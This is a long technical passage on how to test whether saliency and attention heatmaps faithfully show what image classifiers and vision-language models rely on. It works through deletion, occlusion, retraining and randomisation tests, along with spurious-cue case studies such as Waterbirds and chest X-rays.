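*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests that many later studies use. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their heatmap rank, highest first, and records the model's probability for its original answer after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of the image removed. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and each step removes a quarter of the image. With one map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.25. With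 another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.55. The map with the smaller area did better because removing its top-ranked pixels lowered the probability sooner.

An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Both tests assume that the model still gives a meaningful answer when pixels are missing.

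The deletion and insertion tests can rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharp maps, while insertion favours spread-out ones because they restore more of the secondary evidence early on. When Gong and colleagues deleted the top 30% of pixels, attention rollout did better than token activation maps, leaving 58% of the model's normalised score compared with 73%. When they restored those pixels to a blank image, rollout did worse, recovering 38% compared with 45%.

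Patch occlusion tests every part of an image, so it doesn't need a heatmap to start with. Software covers one patch at a time and records how far the model's score drops. A 16 by 16 grid takes 256 runs and produces its own map, which researchers can compare with a heatmap by rank correlation. The method assumes that hiding a patch on its own reveals how much that patch matters. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko's RISE method instead hides many random combinations of regions and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it stayed visible.

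### What to put in place of the missing pixels

Removing a pixel from an image means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region restored to a plain canvas may look like a balloon to a classifier, so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

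Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a convolutional network, ResNet-50, increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. A deletion curve then falls whichever heatmap sets the order of removal. The researchers removed regions in the order given by four explanations: ResNet-50's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a vision transformer and a random one. The predictions flipped about equally fast with all four.

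In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) show that much of the drop in accuracy after pixels are removed can come from unfamiliar inputs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed for classification, but the original network couldn't use it.

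The choice of fill can determine whether a method appears to work. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Replacement for hidden patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
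| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| None (patches masked inside attention) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order when patches were replaced with black, but far better when attention masking was used. The black and white values lay well outside the range of the real scans, which probably explains why even removing patches at random did so much damage. Replacing patches with the scan's own lowest intensity separated the methods almost as well as attention masking.

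### Removing tokens instead of pixels

A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, because it works on a set of tokens and each token carries its position. Jain and colleagues left out the tokens of the hidden patches. The transformer often kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. Removing the patches ranked highest by an explanation computed from the model itself now flipped its predictions faster than using the other three explanations. Masking attention to the hidden patches has a similar effect if it starts in the first layer, because no other token can then take in their content.

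Masking in a later layer, or in the language model that follows an image encoder, is a narrower test because other tokens already contain information from the patch. Masking the duck's token there doesn't remove all the information about the duck. Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped the text tokens after the image from attending to the tokens at an object's position. The models became much worse at locating the object, but their ability to classify it hardly changed. Tokens elsewhere may have carried the information needed for classification, so this result doesn't show that the object's pixels were irrelevant.

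Masking also makes the remaining tokens count for more, because the softmax redistributes the blocked attention to them. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking a route measures how much worse the model does without it, not whether the model normally uses it. The paper therefore also uses patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one input into a run on another. If copying the tokens of a chicken into a run on a duck photograph changes the answer to "chicken", those tokens contain enough information to determine the answer.

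Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, patched single tokens in CLIP. They added noise to an image, restored one token in one layer to its original value and calculated how much of the lost similarity to the text came back:

Γ = (s_patched − s_noisy) / (s_clean − s_noisy)

If the similarity is 0.30 for the clean image, 0.20 for the noisy one and 0.25 after patching, then patching has restored half of the lost similarity and Γ is 0.5. Over 100 samples, the correlation between Γ and the patch's overlap with the described object was only 0.062, and it was similarly low for several larger models.

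Their overlap measure makes the mismatch hard to interpret. They computed the IoU between a single patch and the whole box around the object, so even a patch entirely inside a large box gets a low value. In their main example, a token with a Γ of 0.718 had an IoU of 0.049, which is what a patch inside a box about 20 times its size would get. But several other influential tokens had no overlap at all, so some of the mismatch is real.

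### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining so that the altered images would be familiar to the model. Their procedure, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains new networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. They first tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, a ranking that put the useless features first still seemed to do well, because removing them damaged the model's predictions. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until informative features were removed too.

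In ROAR tests on photographs, maps from three common methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than random rankings. But ROAR retrains the network after removing the highlighted regions, and the retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored. If the original recognised ducks by their bills, a network retrained on images without bills may learn to use the feet instead. ROAR then shows that the bill was replaceable, even though the original relied on it. Retraining is also impractical for a model trained on as much data as CLIP.

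The shape of the removed region also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle, though neither choice used information about the model. They then blurred existing heatmaps, which also adds no information about the model, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A patch-based heatmap already marks solid blocks, so it has an unfair advantage over a speckled pixel map.

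The holes can also reveal the answer, since a duck-shaped hole is good evidence of a duck. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that a network trained on the masks alone could predict the class almost as well as one trained on the altered images. The paper proposes ROAD, which fills holes with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels to make their outlines harder to detect. Song, Cha and Seo found that blurring also improved the ROAD result, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

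### When two patches hold the same evidence

Suppose a model answers "duck" whenever it can see either the bill or the webbed feet, and that each fits in one patch.

| Visible | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|
| Bill and feet | 0.95 |
| Feet only | 0.95 |
| Bill only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Hiding only the bill or only the feet does not change the probability, so single-patch occlusion gives both patches a score of zero, the same as a patch of empty sky. Hiding both lowers the probability by 0.85. A heatmap that correctly marks the bill and the feet would therefore look wrong when compared with this occlusion map.

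In the same case, a deletion curve stays flat until the second of the two patches is removed, then drops. An insertion curve rises as soon as either patch returns, and the other then seems to add nothing. Random masking does better because both patches stand out. If software hides each patch half the time, the average probability is 0.95 for images in which the bill is visible, the same for images in which the feet are visible, and about 0.74 for images in which a given sky patch is visible.

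If the model needs both the bill and the feet, hiding either one removes the answer, so single-patch occlusion assigns the full drop of 0.85 to each.

Redundancy is likely in photographs because neighbouring patches resemble each other and an object usually covers several of them. Hiding every pair of patches in turn on a 14 by 14 grid would take 19,110 runs, and testing larger groups would take far more. It is more practical to hide a whole region, as CCI does with clusters of similar patches, and then to hide everything except that region. If the answer stays the same in both cases, the region is sufficient but not necessary, and there must be more evidence elsewhere.

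### Randomising the weights

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain anything that depends on the weights. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those from normally trained networks.

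Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the researchers randomised the model's weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative scores changed almost immediately, but a bird's outline remained visible after many layers had been randomised, which could hide the change from someone looking only at the outline.

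Adebayo and colleagues offer the test as a way to reject methods, and passing it proves little. For example, a map of raw CLS attention in CLIP would probably pass because random weights produce different attention, even though the map doesn't depend on the phrase. SCLIP's maps failed a related test, the random-matrix experiment.

Whether a method passes the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed, and its maps marked the relevant object. A method can therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because a single central object dominates the map before and after randomisation.

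### Random maps and the SaCo coefficient

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, checked whether common tests distinguish explanation maps from maps of random numbers. They compared ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three image collections, using four measures based on removing more and more of the image. Random maps often scored about as well as advanced methods, and sometimes better. In one photograph of a linnet, the model had lost over 0.9 of its confidence after they removed the top 30% of pixels, whether a good map or a random one set the order. Integrated gradients came first on three of the measures and last on the fourth, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

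They propose the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, or SaCo, which hides one part of the image at a time and takes the size of the heatmap's scores into account. Software ranks the pixels and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces each group in turn with the image's average colour and records the drop in confidence. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score sᵢ also causes the larger drop, the difference in scores counts in the map's favour, and otherwise it counts against it:

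F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

F runs from −1 to 1, and a random map should average about 0. For example, suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding them lowers confidence by 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. The map correctly ranks the first group above the other two, which adds the score differences of 0.3 and 0.5. It ranks the second and third groups in the wrong order, which subtracts their difference of 0.2. Dividing the result, 0.6, by the sum of the three differences, 1.0, gives an F of 0.6.

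Among attention-based methods, those that use gradients and combine several layers score higher on SaCo. The scores are averages across the three transformers on ImageNet, with ten groups.

| Attention map | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 |
| All layers (rollout) | 0.25 |
| Last layer, weighted by gradients | 0.38 |
| All layers, weighted by gradients | 0.46 |

The breast MRI study suggests that gradients help partly because they depend on the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over all the classes, the area under the deletion curve rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention.

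SaCo scores depend on the number of groups. The best method in the table scores 0.60 with 5 groups, 0.46 with 10 and 0.37 with 20. ATTCAT, another attention-based method, scores just below raw attention with 5 groups (both round to 0.32) but far above it with 20 (0.36 against 0.14).

SaCo also has the problems described above. It still fills hidden areas with a constant colour, and it hides each group separately, so it can miss evidence that two groups share. It compares only which drop in confidence is larger, so a tiny difference counts as much as a big one. Ties count in the map's favour, so if a model's confidence didn't depend on the image at all, every map with unequal scores would get a perfect 1.

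Later papers have used SaCo more often than they have tested it. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies it to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video, measuring the change in the predicted pulse wave instead of the change in confidence in a label. Other results qualify the claim that the older measures can't recognise random maps. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports that random maps came last on every faithfulness measure for every type of explanation tested. The breast MRI results suggest that an ordinary deletion curve can separate random maps from good ones if hiding patches doesn't create strange images. But Mumuni and Mumuni found that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion still ranked methods differently, and they attribute much of the inconsistency to unfamiliar inputs.

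### An audit of medical models

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applies several of these tests to models that answer questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. It covers Google's MedGemma-4B, two versions of it fine-tuned to give the same answer when a question is reworded, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B. The controls are two conventional X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM.

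The main attention map came from the last text token, averaged over all heads in layers 10 to 20. On 637 cases from the PadChest collection, the researchers measured how much of the radiologist's box the brightest tenth of the map covered. As controls, they moved the box nearby, moved it far away or changed its size at random. For the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true box, lower than for any of the controls (0.042 to 0.052). Using different groups of layers didn't change the pattern.

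On 643 CheXlocalize cases with more exact outlines, no map from a language model had more than 22% of its total score inside the radiologist's mask. That figure alone isn't evidence of failure, because the DenseNet control had only 20.9% there. Sadanandan and Behzadan rely on comparisons with shuffled maps. Both classifiers clearly beat the shuffled maps, but so did some MedGemma maps. In one fine-tuned version, raw attention improved average precision by 0.107 over the shuffled control, compared with 0.074 for DenseNet.

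Reliance was measured by covering each of an image's 256 patches with grey in turn and recording how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. For Qwen3-VL, the grid was 8 by 8, giving 64 patches. The table shows the rank correlation between these effects and the attention map, and how much of each map fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation | Attention in the box | Occlusion effect in the box |
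|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, selected layers tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

The MedGemma figures come from 474 cases. In all three versions, the marked region affected the answer more than attention suggested. In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, attention often fell inside the box, but covering patches there had little effect.

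LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, yet it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that its attention matches an effect that barely exists. A correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so it can't distinguish a model that depends on the image from one that hardly does.

### How much the audit shows

A correlation of −0.1 is very weak. Squaring it shows that one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. On 300 questions from a second collection, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence suggests that these attention maps don't track the effects of occlusion, but it doesn't show that attention consistently points to the wrong places.

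Single-patch occlusion is also a doubtful standard here, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and hiding one of 256 leaves most of its outline visible. Integrated gradients, which doesn't use attention weights, had an even stronger negative correlation with the size of the occlusion effects (−0.21 to −0.28). When the results of such different methods all conflict with the occlusion results, the occlusion test itself may be flawed. The occlusion correlation for the two classifiers could have served as a positive control and settled this, but the researchers didn't report it. They did test DenseNet with insertion, where its map scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666, a statistically clear but small difference.

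The choice of fill matters less, since no fill they tried made the correlation positive. Hiding a whole region gave much larger effects. For CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model whose attention they couldn't extract, they compared covering the radiologist's box with covering a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, covering the box weakened the answer more than covering the random area did, by 0.57 with grey and 0.69 with blur. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.04 and could have been due to chance.

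The choice of attention map matters more. The audit varied the layers but didn't try selected heads, and a few heads can locate an object that doesn't show up when heads are averaged. Using attention from the last text token may also have been a poor choice. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the audited models, on multiple-choice questions about ordinary photographs. They selected 100 heads by how strongly a given text token attended to the correct region, then stopped those heads from attending to the image.

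Blocking heads selected using the words of a request such as "Find the truck." lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.13. Blocking 250 random sets of heads from the same layers had almost no effect, and blocking heads selected using the last token of the prompt had none. For the heads selected using the request's words, blocking the image only from the last token did not lower the probability, but blocking it from the tokens of the question and answer options lowered it by 0.14. In that test, the information reached the answer through the words of the question, a route that a map of the last token's attention would have missed.

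Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model needed the heads, not whether the heads' maps ranked image regions correctly, so their result doesn't show that better heads would pass the medical audit. It does mean the audit can't rule out every attention map. That limit doesn't affect the audit's practical conclusion that looking at these heatmaps is not a reliable way to check what the model used.

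### A minimum protocol

The following steps are enough for a basic test of whether a highlighted region drove an answer.

1. Run the model with a blank image and with an unrelated one. If the answer almost never changes, no region of the image can explain it.
2. Choose the text token, layers and heads on a separate set of images. Record the model's score for its original answer, because a test that only counts changed answers misses smaller effects.
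3. Hide the highlighted region as a whole, then hide at least 20 other regions of the same size and shape, one at a time. A region chosen at random would have the largest effect of the 21 only about 5% of the time. A single random comparison isn't enough. When Kadir and Sonntag redirected the attention of random sets of heads, individual sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84.
4. Repeat the test with a different fill and, if the model allows it, with the tokens left out before the first layer. If the result depends on the fill, report that instead of choosing the best one.
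5. Show the model only the highlighted region. If this preserves the answer but hiding the region doesn't remove it, look for the same evidence elsewhere and hide both places together.
6. Repeat the removal test with the map for an unrelated word and with a map from a copy of the model with random weights, but always measure the original model's answer. If either map does as well as the real one, the test hasn't shown that the heatmap contains information about this answer.
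7. Report the results for every image tested, including those where hiding the region had no effect, and repeat the test on a second collection.

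## Telling whether a model relies on background or other spurious cues

Suppose a heatmap for "waterbird" marks the lake instead of the duck. The map may be wrong about the model, or it may accurately show that the model recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. To tell which, a tester has to change only the lake, then only the duck.

### Four cases and the test that separates them

| | Model relies on the bird | Model relies on the background |
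|---|---|---|
| Map marks the bird | Accurate map of a sound model | Misleading map that hides a fault |
| Map marks the background | Misleading map that raises a false alarm | Accurate map of a faulty model |

A heatmap shows only which row applies. For example, CLIP's inverted similarity maps can put a sound model in the lower row. The column depends on how the output changes with the image, so finding it requires at least four pictures: a waterbird and a landbird, each on water and on land. The probabilities of "waterbird" below are from four imaginary models.

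| Model | Duck on lake | Duck in forest | Sparrow on lake | Sparrow in forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly uses the bird | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B, mostly uses the background | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C, accepts either | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| D, needs both | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A test set with only ducks on lakes and sparrows in forests can't distinguish these models, because they all give the same answers on it. With all four pictures, changing the bird shifts model A's probability by about 0.83 on average, and changing the background shifts it by about 0.08. For model B, the shifts are 0.20 for the bird and 0.70 for the background.

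The test needs both halves to catch model C's fault. Moving the duck into the forest changes nothing, so a tester who stopped there would conclude that the model ignores the background. Its reliance on the background appears only when the sparrow is on the lake. Averages would also hide the difference between C and D, since both models average 0.45 for the bird and 0.45 for the background.

Cutting out a duck and pasting it into a forest also adds sharp edges and mismatched lighting. Pasting the duck onto a different lake controls for this. If the probability falls as much as it did in the forest, the pasting probably caused the drop.

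### Maps and models on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem, consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land and water. Its 4,795 training images include only 56 waterbirds on land. A model can therefore score well on average by using the background. For this reason, researchers also report its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background it handles worst.

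Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned several models on this dataset. They placed each of 11,788 birds on both water and land backgrounds and measured how often a correct answer stayed the same when the background changed. They also tested the models on scenes of land and water with no bird. The last column gives the share of these scenes that a model classified as familiar, at a confidence threshold where it classified 95% of the bird pictures as familiar.

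| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Answers unchanged by the new background (%) | Birdless scenes accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 56.8 |
| BiT-M-R50x3, a convolutional network | 80.5 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| DeiT-B/16, a ViT with less pretraining | 44.6 | 71.9 | – |

The first two models look almost equally sound when only the background changes. But the convolutional network accepted nearly every birdless scene, and even ViT-B/16 accepted more than half. (This confidence score measures how familiar a picture looks to the model, which is related to reliance but not the same thing.)

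Ghosal and colleagues also drew attention rollout maps for ViT-B/16, marking the patches that each patch attended to most. The marks fell on beaks, claws and plumage, even for a waterbird on land, which they took as a sign that the model was using the right features. The background swap supports their conclusion, but the maps add little to it. They leave out the CLS token, which determines the answer. They would help identify a sound model only if the maps of DeiT-B/16, which often changes its answer with the background, looked clearly different.

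CLIP's attention map can look good even when the model does badly. *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) averaged the CLS token's attention over all the layers and heads of CLIP ViT-L/14, then compared the smallest set of patches that held half of this attention with the bird's outline. The overlap was 70.0%, high enough to suggest that CLIP was using the bird. Yet without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP's accuracy was 84.4% on average and only 45.3% in the worst group.

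To see how much the background contributed, Wu and Cai hid the bird and gave CLIP the rest of the picture. When the background alone was more similar to "waterbird" than to "landbird", the full image usually was too. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it would appear even in a model that used only the bird if most waterbirds in the sample were on water. Their method for removing bias is a better test, since it alters the background but not the bird's pixels. It raised accuracy in the worst group to 71.6%, so the original backgrounds must have caused many of the errors.

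### Hiding whole regions with CCI

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) proposes CCI (concept cluster importance), a method for CLIP that builds a heatmap by hiding each region of an image in turn and colouring that region by how far the image's similarity to the text falls.

CCI first uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the image's patch tokens into seven groups of similar patches. A duck's patches tend to end up together, as do the patches of the lake. The method then blocks attention to one group at a time by setting its attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those patches a weight of zero. If *s* is the original similarity between image and text, and sₖ is the similarity with group *k* blocked, the group's score in the heatmap is

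wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Suppose the similarity is 0.30, and that it falls to 0.24 when the duck is blocked, 0.27 when the lake is blocked and 0.29 when the sky is blocked. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and dividing each by their total gives scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every patch in a group gets the same score, regardless of how much it contributed by itself.

The formula gives odd scores when blocking a group raises the similarity. If blocking the sky raised it to 0.37, the falls would add up to only 0.02, and the scores would be 3, 1.5 and −3.5.

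It is also unclear in which layers CCI blocks attention. Agarwal and colleagues describe blocking it in every layer, but the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking it only in the last layer, which would leave in place any information that had already spread to other patches.

Agarwal and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy in deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet photographs. They filled the deleted areas with random noise and stopped each test once about half of the image had been deleted or inserted.

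| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.2848 | 0.3335 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.3115 | 0.3832 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.3356 | 0.3611 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.3417 | 0.2682 |
| Raw attention | 0.3831 | 0.2492 |
| Rollout | 0.4082 | 0.2803 |

CCI did best on both tests. Part of its lead on deletion may be because it ranks regions by the effect of hiding them, which is close to what the test measures. Its solid blocks may also help, as they can in ROAR. Even so, a map based on hiding regions is better suited to finding spurious cues than one based on attention weights. CCI was the weakest method in Ye and colleagues' test on small objects, but that test measured localisation.

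### Why the maps blame the background so rarely

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to re-examine CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs. For each kind of animal, it has photographs with an easy background, where CLIP does well, and a hard one, where it does worse. For bitterns, for example, the easy background is grass and the hard one is trees. The gap in accuracy seems to show that CLIP relies on the background.

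CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the photographs in the easy half and 46.6% in the hard half. For each error, Agarwal and colleagues made a CCI map for the label that CLIP had chosen. They compared the map with outlines of the foreground and background from GroundedSAM, a segmentation system, and attributed the error to whichever the map matched better. They attributed 6.23% of the errors in the easy half and 7.26% in the hard half to the background.

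If these are shares of the errors, as they appear to be, the background caused errors in about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The background would then explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two halves. Agarwal and colleagues attribute many of the other errors to confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. They also note that the halves can differ in other ways, such as the flamingos' pose.

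Their own dataset, COVAR, gives a different impression. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used the image editor Emu2 to put each object on 20 new backgrounds, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. On these 33,000 images, CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate than on the originals. The drop was close to zero for chimpanzees and warplanes and more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

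CCI attributed 15.6% of CLIP's errors on these images to the background. CLIP got 47.8% of the images wrong, so these errors were about 7.5% of all the images. They explain at most 7.5 of the 23.78 points lost, even assuming the background caused no errors in the original photographs. Either CCI misses much of the background's effect, or something besides the background changed.

CCI could easily miss an error caused by the background, because its map explains the score of one label, while the error depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose the animal in a photograph gives "alligator lizard" a score of 0.25 and another lizard 0.24, and a new beach background adds 0.02 to the other lizard only. CLIP then picks the wrong lizard, with a score of 0.26. The beach contributed only about 8% of that score, so the map for the chosen label falls almost entirely on the animal, and the analysis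 would count the error as a confusion between similar animals. A map of the difference between the two scores would mark the beach, which caused the error.

The outlines also put some spurious cues in the foreground. Agarwal and colleagues asked GroundedSAM to include other foreground objects along with the named one, so when CLIP labelled a polar bear "bucket" because there was a bucket in the picture, the error counted as foreground-driven. The category doesn't show whether a model used the named object or something next to it.

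The image editing may also account for some of the lost accuracy. In a study described in the supplement, 41 participants gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, so serious damage is unlikely. But people may not notice a small change in a lizard's scales, and traces of editing that people can't see may affect CLIP's predictions.

In COVAR, every object appears on all 20 backgrounds, including some that suit it. Comparing these edited images with each other would largely cancel out the effect of editing. If CLIP recognises a shark much more often in edited images of the ocean than in edited images of a living room, editing alone is unlikely to be the reason.

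Agarwal and colleagues also grouped CLIP's answers by background, which requires no heatmap. Averaged over all the objects, the railway track led mostly to "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", the desert to "Arabian camel" and the swamp to "bullfrog". Since the same objects appeared on every background, this is good evidence that the background affected the answers, though it doesn't show how many errors the background caused.

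Shrinking the objects by extending the scene around them had a larger effect. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. For a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, the share was 50.7%. Part of this may be due to the map's resolution. At the most extreme setting, an object that had filled the original image would be about as wide as one 32-pixel patch, so a cluster of patches could hardly separate it from its surroundings.

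### An attention head that marks printed text on X-rays

Chest X-rays often carry printed text, such as a hospital code in a corner. A model can learn to associate a hospital's code with the diseases common there, then fail at another hospital. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the part of a model that reads such text.

They gave 200 chest X-rays to ViT-Base/16 and examined all 144 attention heads. In the first X-ray they examined, one head in layer 8 gave 34.6% of its attention to the patch with the text "D CLINO", and the highest weight from any other head was 12.4%. They counted an image as affected if this head gave the top-left corner at least twice as much attention per patch as the centre, which was true of 123 of the 200 images. On average, the head gave the corner 57.5 times as much attention as the centre in the affected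 images, and 0.77 times as much in the others.

To test whether the text itself attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with plain grey, but the grey square attracted even more attention. When they filled the corner with realistic tissue instead, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others.

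This is good evidence about where the head attends and why, but the head can't have developed as a shortcut for diagnosing disease, because the model had learned only from ordinary photographs. Images with more contrast in the corner were more likely to be affected, so the head may simply respond to small, high-contrast details.

Removing the head had little effect on the diagnoses of either model tested. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed it from a related model fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays, the diagnosis changed in only 10 of the 200 images. The changes were about as common in images where the head attended to text (4.9%) as in the others (5.2%). In a second classifier, removing the head changed one diagnosis in 200.

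Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other parts of the model carry the same information. Their evidence is that when they removed two more heads along with the first, the changes were again no more common in the affected images (9.8% against 11.7%). But they chose these heads for their concentrated attention, without showing that the heads attended to text. The heads' highest weight on any single patch was only about 0.09. The result fits equally well with a model that reads the text through many heads and one whose diagnosis doesn't depend on the text.

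Painting out the text and rerunning the diagnostic models could distinguish these explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report how painting it out affected the head's attention, but not how it affected the diagnosis. Their claim that the head reveals a fault that can't be seen in the model's answers therefore goes beyond the evidence. A full test would also add one hospital's text to another hospital's X-rays, because removing text may leave a model's diagnosis unchanged even if adding misleading text would change it.

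After the researchers fine-tuned all of ViT-Base/16's layers on X-rays, 121 of the 123 affected images still showed the attention pattern. This doesn't show that training made the model depend on it.

### Removing one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure reliance directly instead of reading attention weights. They remove one of an image's 196 patch tokens, record how far the probability of the correct class falls, and repeat this for every patch. They then compare the patches inside the named object's box with those outside it:

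average index = mean fall outside / mean fall inside

maximum index = largest fall outside / largest fall inside

A value above 1 means that the patches outside the box matter more. Suppose removing the two patches inside a box lowers the probability by 0.10 and 0.02, and removing the four outside lowers it by 0.15, 0.01, 0 and 0. The average index is 0.04 / 0.06, or about 0.67, which suggests that the object matters more. The maximum index is 0.15 / 0.10, or 1.5, because one patch outside the box has a larger effect than either patch inside it.

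This makes the maximum index good at detecting small cues. In ImageNet, it picked out photographs whose most influential patches lay on a watermark. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues also fine-tuned models to classify breast masses in mammograms and found images in which the models relied on tissue outside the breast.

Like single-patch occlusion, this approach may miss a lake because many patches contain the same evidence. Blocking a whole cluster, as CCI does, works better in this case. Neither method determines which cues are legitimate. That depends on the outline and on what the user wants the model to learn.

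Among ImageNet photographs that all three tested models classified correctly, "space bar" had one of the highest maximum indices, at 4.99 for the ordinary supervised model. ImageNet's box encloses only the space bar, but the rest of the keyboard is a reasonable clue to what it is. Hockey pucks and ping-pong balls also scored high, because they may fill only a single patch and the models used the players and the surroundings. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues traced other high values to boxes that people had drawn inconsistently.

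Training method also made a difference among three models with the same architecture. For correctly classified images, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.68 for MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches, and 0.35 for DINO. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues suggest that DINO may be the most robust. A test with changed backgrounds could check this.

### Whether people find unknown cues with heatmaps

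All these tests are easier when someone already suspects a specific cue, such as the lake or the hospital code. Heatmaps would be especially valuable if they could reveal a cue nobody had thought of.

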